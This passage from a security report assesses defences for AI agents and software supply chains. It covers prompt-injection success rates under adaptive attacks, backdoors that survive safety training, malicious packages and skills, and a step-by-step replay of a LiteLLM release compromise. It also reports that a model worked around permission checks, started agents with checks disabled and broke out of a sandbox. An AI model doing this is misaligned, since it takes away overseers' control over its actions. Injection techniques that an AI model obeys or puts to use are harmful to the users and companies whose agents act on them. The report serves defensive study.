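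Such a check can still catch a careless attacker. If the reviewer receives only the proposed payment, without the text that contains the trigger, it may behave normally and object. But a trigger such as the date, which the SilentCall experiment used, could still reach the reviewer. A reviewer from another developer does not share the first model's weights, though it could have its own backdoor, like the poisoned filter that Lelle trained.

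More safety training may not remove the problem. The Sleeper Agents experiment showed that backdoors introduced during training can survive later safety training, and Chu cites NeuroStrike, an attack on individual neurons that survives training on human feedback.

### A genuine partner under an attacker's control

Suppose an intruder takes over the carrier's agent. The agent still logs in with its real credential and its card still has a valid signature, so when it reports that a shipment has arrived, the invoice agent pays.

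The message passes through the model and any filter, so either might catch it. But a false delivery report can read exactly like a true one. To detect a false report, the wholesaler needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as its warehouse's own record.

Unusual requests are easier to catch. If the carrier's agent asks for another supplier's bank details, a well-trained model may refuse, so a capable attacker would try to make the request look like a necessary step. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that the strongest attacking model it tested was better than the others at disguising requests this way.

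### How well training and filters catch attacks in text

Malicious skills, poisoned tool descriptions and messages from other agents often work through text that the model reads, so safety training and filters can help considerably against them. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models follow fewer than 1 percent of the attacks that people wrote for a public competition. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is its most robust yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

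Rates measured on known attacks are weak evidence of how well a defence will work against an attacker who can try again. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated purposes, such as booking tutors and recording health data. In that example, the user asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker's text, hidden in a tool's reply, has to make the agent record particular blood-pressure values.

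Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in eight teams. They received a score for every attempt, shared notes, and had 320 attempts in total. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66 scenarios.

The table compares this result with others. VentureBeat reported the Claude figures from Anthropic's February documentation. The filter result comes from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence.

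| What researchers tested | Known attack or single attempt | Adaptive or repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve defences, 2025 | Nearly 0% | Over 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the filter PIGuard | 0% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under 1% for recent Gemini models | 13% within 150 attempts, 34% within 320 |
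| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | Not reported | 95% within 150 attempts, 99% within 320 |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Results also depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

Repeated attempts are also not independent. If every attempt on the graphical interface had the same independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the success rate would have reached 1 − 0.822^20 ≈ 98 percent after 20 attempts. It was 78.6 percent after 200, so some attacks must have had almost no chance of succeeding, however often the attacker repeated them.

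Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon kept succeeding as the attempts continued, however, with 13 scenarios broken in the first 150 attempts and another 21 in the next 170. The attacker's model also mattered, since Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack for 150 attempts when three older Gemini models led them. A defence that looks complete today may therefore weaken when attackers get a better model.

These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The goals were harmless actions, and a model might refuse an obviously criminal one. The researchers had also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with those protections on, against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, their method still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. A real fraudster seldom gets 320 scored attempts on the wholesaler's agent, but the publisher of a skill can test versions privately against the same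 model and release only the one that works.

Filters can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. PIGuard cut the share that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. A company might do better by giving more precise instructions, such as "Pay invoice 4471 to the account on file" instead of "deal with the post". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an older, undefended model, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action most open and 13.9 percent when the user specified the task fully.

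### Limits enforced outside the agent

Narrow permissions, sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs) and blocked outgoing connections can limit the damage from an attack that nobody has recognised, but how well they work depends on where they are enforced.

Suppose the wholesaler allows payments only to accounts on an approved list. If the rule is in the system prompt, persuasive text may lead the agent to ignore it. If it is in the agent's code, persuasion no longer works, but a malicious package in the same process can remove the rule. If the bank enforces the rule, the attacker would also have to get past the bank's check.

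*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces permissions outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and an adaptive one 2.6 percent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time in the test with the messaging service Slack. Adaptive attacks have defeated other defences over 90 percent of the time, so the contrast is encouraging, but the paper calls it suggestive because only one handwritten adaptive attack was tried. That attack may have been weak, since it succeeded less often than the standard one. Permissions outside the model also give little protection from malware if the program enforcing them runs inside the agent's process.

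Controls close to the agent have failed in practice. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome. The browser extension required a user's click before it ran certain built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's email.

An agent can also get around a control without any attacker. Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, so the protection a sandbox gives depends on the software that enforces it.

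Controls outside the agent also have a trusted computing base, which includes anyone who can change their settings. In October, the LiteLLM attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions on LiteLLM's release repository. Similarly, keeping the approved list at the bank adds little protection if the invoice agent's credentials allow changes to it.

Permissions also cannot prevent harm through actions the agent needs to take. A coding agent must be allowed to edit code, and that permission also covers the line that a gateway has altered. Blocking unknown addresses will stop some stolen data from leaving, but malware may still be able to send data through a service the agent has to use.

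### Which defences work against which attacks

In the table, "stops" means that the attack fails however the attacker words or times it, provided the defence itself is intact.

| Attack | Safety training | Filters | Approval prompts | Limits outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A package steals credentials | No effect: the code runs without the model | No effect: the stolen data never reaches the filter | No effect: the agent proposes no action | Reduces: firewalls block some transfers, and narrow tokens are worth less |
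| A stranger attacks an exposed model server | No effect: the attacker contacts the server directly | No effect: the attack bypasses the filter | No effect: the agent proposes no action | Stops: a closed network refuses the connection |
| A skill or tool description gives harmful instructions | Reduces: the model may refuse | Reduces: adapted wording often gets through | Reduces: a person may notice, unless the step looks routine | Reduces: the agent can act only within its permissions |
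| A model has a backdoor | Reduces: newer methods remove some backdoors, but standard training often fails | Reduces: monitoring can catch tool calls nobody requested | Reduces: a person may notice a strange action | Reduces: the model can act only within the agent's permissions |
| A gateway changes the account in a payment | No effect: the change comes after the model's reply | Reduces: screening after the gateway catches some changes | Reduces: a person may spot the wrong account | Stops: the bank refuses an account that is not on the list |
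| A gateway changes a line of code | No effect: the change comes after the model's reply | Reduces: detectors caught 30 percent at best | Reduces: a careful reader may spot the line | No effect: the agent has permission to edit code |
| A compromised partner sends a false report | No effect: the report can read like a true one | No effect: the text contains nothing suspicious | Reduces: a person can check the warehouse's record | Reduces: a payment limit caps the loss |

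## Defences for the software, models and protocols

Each control outside the agent checks one specific property, such as a file's hash, its age or the workflow that published it. Many of the failures in 2026 happened because attackers changed something the control did not check.

### Pinning by hash

An installer normally requests a package by name and version and accepts whatever file the registry returns. With a hash pin, it also computes the file's hash and stops if the result differs from the one in the lockfile. A match proves that the file is the same one the developers pinned, but not that it is safe.

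Pinning only the version number gives weaker protection. Someone with a stolen publishing token may be able to add a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and a version pin would accept it. Attackers can also redirect version tags, as they did with Trivy's in March. LiteLLM lists its unpinned copy of Trivy as one cause of its March incident, along with a shared build environment and long-lived release credentials.

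Pinned versions go out of date, so somebody has to update them. A bot that updates them within minutes of each release removes most of the protection that pinning provides.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, or *cooldown*, makes the installer or update bot ignore any version younger than a chosen age. It protects a company if the registry removes the malicious version before it reaches that age. A one-day wait would have had these results in 2026:

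| Attack | Time the malicious version was available | Avoided by a one-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy's version tags, March | Attackers changed the code behind existing versions | No, because the versions were already old |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Axios, March | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Cloned Paperclip skills, July | 22 days after the malicious change | No |
| MemOS, September | Under a day on PyPI, unknown on npm | Yes on PyPI, unclear on npm |
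| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM container images, October | About 2 hours 40 minutes | Only if image updates also waited |
| agent-framework, November | 45 to 55 minutes | Yes |

Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reaches the same conclusion about the three March attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review that found waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases in 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026.

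Widely reported incidents mostly involve popular packages, which researchers check first. Malware in less popular packages can last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. That campaign lasted longer than any practical waiting period.

Waiting before adopting new package versions has become much easier to set up. Nesbitt (2026) traces the feature back to update bots such as Depfu, which introduced it in 2019 to reduce the number of proposed changes rather than to stop attacks. Yarn and pnpm, two alternatives to npm's own installer, added a minimum package age in September 2025, and npm followed some months later, according to Datadog Security Labs. In July 2026, GitHub's update bot Dependabot made a three-day wait the default, so projects that use it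 now get this protection automatically.

Dependabot's wait delays only the updates it proposes. A developer or agent who runs an install command can still get a five-minute-old release, unless the installer has its own waiting period. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports the security firm Bloom Security's estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and nearly 350 on a developer's. The article also gives a rate of two to three installations a day for developer machines, or only 60 to 90 a month. The figures agree if the daily rate applies to each of the five or more agents on such a machine.

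A waiting period in the installer's settings also covers these agents, as long as they cannot edit the settings. That condition matters because, in the study by Qu and colleagues, the only skill that succeeded with all three models in Claude Code worked by changing a package settings file.

A common objection is that somebody has to install a release first, so if everyone waited, the malware would simply strike a day later. Willison, who recommends waiting, acknowledges that it relies on the hope that attacks "will be spotted by someone else". But that someone need not be a victim. Suppose scanners discover malicious releases at a steady rate of s per hour and victims at a rate of v. The probability that a release is still undiscovered after w hours is

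e^(−(s + v)w).

If every user waits, v is zero and the probability is e^(−sw). If scanners alone took a hypothetical 12 hours on average to detect a malicious release, about 14 percent of such releases would still be undetected after one day and about 0.25 percent after three. Researchers identified the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages in under two hours. But scanners are not always the first to detect an attack; engineers discovered the March release of LiteLLM, for example, because it crashed their machines. For malware that stays dormant, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for two weeks, s may be close to zero until the malware becomes active.

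A registry can also scan a release before anyone installs it. npm lets projects *stage* a release, which holds it back until a maintainer approves it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a staged release only after the malware scan has finished.

The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that security fixes also arrive late. LiteLLM argues that this delay has become more dangerous because attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade. It now releases fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first. This protects some users sooner, but the rest remain exposed to a flaw that more people know about. A company that waits three days for routine updates therefore needs a faster process for urgent fixes, in which a person checks that the fix is genuine.

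### Scanners and AI reviewers

Many dependency scanners compare a project's packages with published security advisories, so a clean result proves only that nobody has issued an advisory for those versions. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories did not cover some malicious npm packages.

Other scanners examine the code itself, and attackers respond by splitting malicious code across several packages. *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026) summarises Amazon's findings on npm packages linked to North Korea. One package can contain encrypted content, another the code to decrypt it, and a third the code to fetch or run the result. A scanner that examines each package separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

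An AI reviewer could in principle connect the pieces, but it has to read text that the attacker wrote, which might include a code comment claiming that a security team has already approved an odd-looking function. Despite the article's title, Wes finds no public proof that the North Korean operators have got an AI reviewer to approve malware. Amazon expects such attempts to increase, and nobody knows how often malicious text has changed a real verdict.

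However, attackers have exploited the access AI assistants have in a pipeline. Wes describes a case involving the coding agent Cline, in which text in a bug report reached an AI agent that could run commands. The agent's job shared stored files with other jobs, and poor separation of credentials made an unauthorised npm release possible.

A company can limit this risk by giving the reviewer no secrets and no ability to run commands or change files. An attacker who manipulates the reviewer then gains only a wrong verdict. The company should also use the verdict only to block packages. An attacker would gain much more from manipulating the reviewer if a favourable verdict let a package skip the waiting period or a human review.

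### Short-lived credentials and the Trusted Publishing flaw

GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set out a plan to end npm's older tokens that November and recommended Trusted Publishing, which PyPI also offers, as the replacement. On npm it works in three steps:

1. A maintainer registers the GitHub repository and workflow file that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token.
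3. npm compares that token with the registration and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

This proves that the request came from a repository and workflow with the registered names. GitHub's identity tokens also contain permanent numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm did not check them until October 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, anyone could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. Reused account names on Hugging Face had created the same problem for models.

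Bloom Security discovered the flaw and carried out the whole attack on its own package. The resulting release had a valid provenance attestation, which correctly named the attacker's repository. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. According to Adebayo, Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them. It is unknown whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

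Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A registration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it also tied existing registrations to their repositories, so a maintainer who has renamed or moved a repository should check its registration.

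Another gap arises when a registration covers a workflow's filename on any branch. Proulx (2026) investigated malicious npm packages published under Red Hat's name and found that every check had passed. The attackers exploited this gap by running the publishing workflow from a throwaway branch, where the main branch's protection did not apply. A project can close the gap by filling in the optional field for a GitHub *environment* on npm's registration form and restricting that environment to chosen branches or to runs that a person has approved. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* estimates that this takes about five minutes per package, or three and a half hours for a project with 42 packages.

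### Approvals that an owner cannot switch off

Anyone who takes over an account that can change an approval rule can get around it, so those accounts need protection too. At LiteLLM, anyone with the owner's token could switch off the releaser's restrictions because GitHub lets owners relax the rules.

The final approval therefore needs to happen where the owner's token can't grant it. That could be a registry that requires a separate login, or a signing device that somebody has to touch. npm's staged releases come close to this, but LiteLLM publishes to PyPI, so it can't use them. Requiring such an approval could also leave a project unable to publish an urgent fix if the person responsible for the device is asleep or has lost it.

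Registries can also slow an attacker who has just taken over an account. Since June 2026, GitHub has made high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to object, but it would not stop an intruder who controls the owner's computer and has no need to change the email address.

### What a provenance attestation proves

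SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades how far a buyer can rely on the record of a build. Two of its build levels matter most here:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build service produces an authenticated provenance record | An impostor who builds the package somewhere else | Hostile code inside the build obtains a genuine record |
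| Build Level 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and from its signing secrets | One build poisoning another or reaching the signing key | The service faithfully builds malicious source code |

The difference mattered in May, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages during the Mini Shai-Hulud outbreak. SLSA (2026) reconstructs the attack. An outsider's proposed change ran code in a workflow with too many privileges. That code altered a cache of downloaded packages, which the release workflow later reused. When the release ran, the planted code read the identity token from the build machine's memory and published directly to npm.

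The packages' attestations accurately named the repository, the workflow and the main branch, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, although several reports credited the packages with Level 3. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked the attack by keeping the release build away from the altered store. This seems right for the route the attackers took, but Level 3 does not cover the overprivileged workflow that let them in, and an intruder in that workflow might have found another way to steal credentials.

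On GitHub, a project can reach Level 3 by running its builds through a shared workflow that individual developers do not control. The project then has to trust the people who maintain the workflow, so the improvement depends on how well they protect the workflow.

Some further checks can fill part of the gap:

- SLSA's *Source Track* records how a change entered the source code, including whether the required reviews took place. It would expose a skipped review, but two stolen accounts can still produce a valid one.
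- An alert can flag releases from failed builds. Both TanStack builds that published malware ended in failure because a test had found a problem. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have detected the attack within minutes.
- An independent *rebuilder* can compile the same source on separate machines and compare the results. This resembles the countermeasure to Thompson's compiler. It works only if clean builds are reproducible, meaning that they give identical files every time.

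Rebuilding LiteLLM from its public source code would have exposed the October release, which contained a folder that was not in any public commit. Level 3 alone would not have prevented that release, because the attacker had made the official pipeline build from a malicious repository.

Signing has the same limit. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with *keyless* signing, which ties each signature to the workflow that made it. An intruder can no longer copy a permanent key, but can still make the official pipeline sign malware, as happened in October.

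### Signed models and component inventories

A model's publisher can sign its files too. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key released exactly these files. If the wholesaler already knew the right key, it could check the signature and detect a model that somebody had uploaded under an abandoned account name or swapped in cloud storage. The check would not reveal a backdoor, because a publisher can sign poisoned weights without knowing they are poisoned.

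The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the chat template, any adapter and the scripts that load the model. Compressing a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches, and the buyer has to trust whoever made the compressed copy. A company can avoid this by compressing a signed original itself, though it would still have to test the result for backdoors that appear only after the weights are rounded.

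Safe file formats such as safetensors keep code out of the weights file, but they don't protect against a separate malicious script like the one that came with the fake Privacy Filter.

A *component inventory*, often called a bill of materials, lists the software and models in a deployment. It speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't prevent one. When news of LiteLLM 1.107.0 broke, a company with a good inventory could look up every affected machine, including those where another package had installed LiteLLM, instead of having to search for them.

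Inventories miss code that developers copied from other projects, such as the flawed code that spread between model servers. They also go out of date quickly where agents install software. At Bloom's average rate, a list the wholesaler updates monthly would be missing about 70 packages per machine by the end of the month, not counting their dependencies. An inventory for agents therefore has to record components as the agents load them.

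### Identity and permissions between agents

A valid signature on an agent card does not prove that the agent has the skills it advertises, so a company also has to check the card's text, for example with the SecCard tool. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine AI judges on artificial cards, the judges caught between 25.8 and 92.3 percent of the attacks, so a company would have to test the model it plans to use. A2A leaves signatures optional, so a client that insists on them would turn away honest partners who have not signed their cards.

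The receiving agent also has to identify the user behind each request, and with Eon's workaround it must rely on the sender's claim. It is safer for the company's login service to issue a signed token that names both the user and the agent acting for them, because the receiving agent can then check the signature itself.

Companies can buy some of these defences. LiteLLM's gateway records who started each request to a shared agent and applies that person's permissions and spending limits. This is convenient, but it makes the gateway a more valuable target, because an attacker who took it over could invent users or ignore their limits.

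Permissions should also shrink each time one agent hands work to another. If R₀ is what the first requester may do and Gₖ is what the sender grants at handover k, the rights that remain are

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ ∩ Gₖ,

so no agent in the chain can pass on more than it received. Each grant needs a signature that later agents cannot alter, and the system carrying out the final action has to check the whole chain.

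Suppose an accounts clerk asks the wholesaler's mailbox agent to process the morning's invoices. The clerk's grant covers paying existing suppliers at the accounts on file, up to 10,000 euros, but not changing those accounts. The fraudster's hidden text can still cause the mailbox agent to request a change of account, but the invoice agent's records system would reject the request because the chain of grants from the clerk never included the right to make that change. Grants are difficult to choose because the fraud succeeds if they are too broad, while grants that are too narrow require the clerk to approve so many exceptions that they start approving them out of habit.

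### Secrets, outgoing connections and revocation

The first measure on the machines themselves is to keep secrets away from code that does not need them. In March, LiteLLM's source-code scanner could read a publishing token it did not need. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes how the project then moved its tests into isolated environments and its releases into a separate repository. This protects against a malicious test tool, but it did not protect against the October attacker, whose stolen token was valid in both repositories.

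Restricting outgoing connections can stop stolen data from leaving, and a list of permitted destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones. The blogger dyb points out that Mini Shai-Hulud sent its data through an encrypted peer-to-peer network, which is harder to block than a single server. A machine allowed to contact only the model provider, the bank and the mail server would still block that connection. The agent-framework stealer did not retry after a failed connection, so such a list would probably have stopped it. However, the list must be updated for each new tool, and an agent that browses the web cannot work from a short list.

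Revoking stolen credentials limits the damage only if none are missed. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, and treated every credential it owned as stolen. This stopped all normal work for a time, whereas revoking the single key that leaked in May would have been far less disruptive.

### Replaying the October attack on LiteLLM

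Wang describes the October attack in enough detail to match each step with a control that could have stopped it. The costs in the table are estimates based on how each control works.

| Step | Control that would have broken it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A master key enters a public repository | A scan for secrets before each upload | Occasional false alarms |
| The key still works 136 days later | Revoking it on the day of the leak | Minutes of work and a short interruption |
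| The agent platform yields the owner's token | A machine account that can only propose changes | Some setup, and separate permissions for each repository |
| Workflows on unreviewed branches send out secrets | Secrets available only to reviewed branches, and a list of permitted destinations | Some tests have to wait for a review |
| The owner's token switches off the releaser's restrictions | Final approval in a system outside the owner's control | Slower releases and a risk of lockout |
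| Two stolen accounts start and approve the release | The office device, if the owner's token could not remove the requirement | Somebody has to be at the office |
| The pipeline builds and signs malware | An independent rebuild from the public source code before release | A second build system and reproducible builds |
| Customers install the release | A one-day wait for packages and images | Later fixes |
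| The malware collects keys and sends them away | Separate secrets and a list of permitted destinations | Regular maintenance |

Wang's later account shows that the controls the attacker had to defeat were not independent. It replaced LiteLLM's statement from the day of the attack, which said they were. Three independent controls that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand, but if one token can switch off all three, the chance of failure is the chance of losing that token. After 10 October, every control inside LiteLLM's GitHub organisation depended on the owner's account, so adding another rule there would have achieved little.

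The first two controls in the table are among the cheapest, but they must work every time. LiteLLM's team knew about the leaked key and still failed to revoke it. As a customer, the wholesaler could not have revoked that key or narrowed that token. It can apply only the controls in the last two rows, plus the rebuild if it is willing to pay for one.
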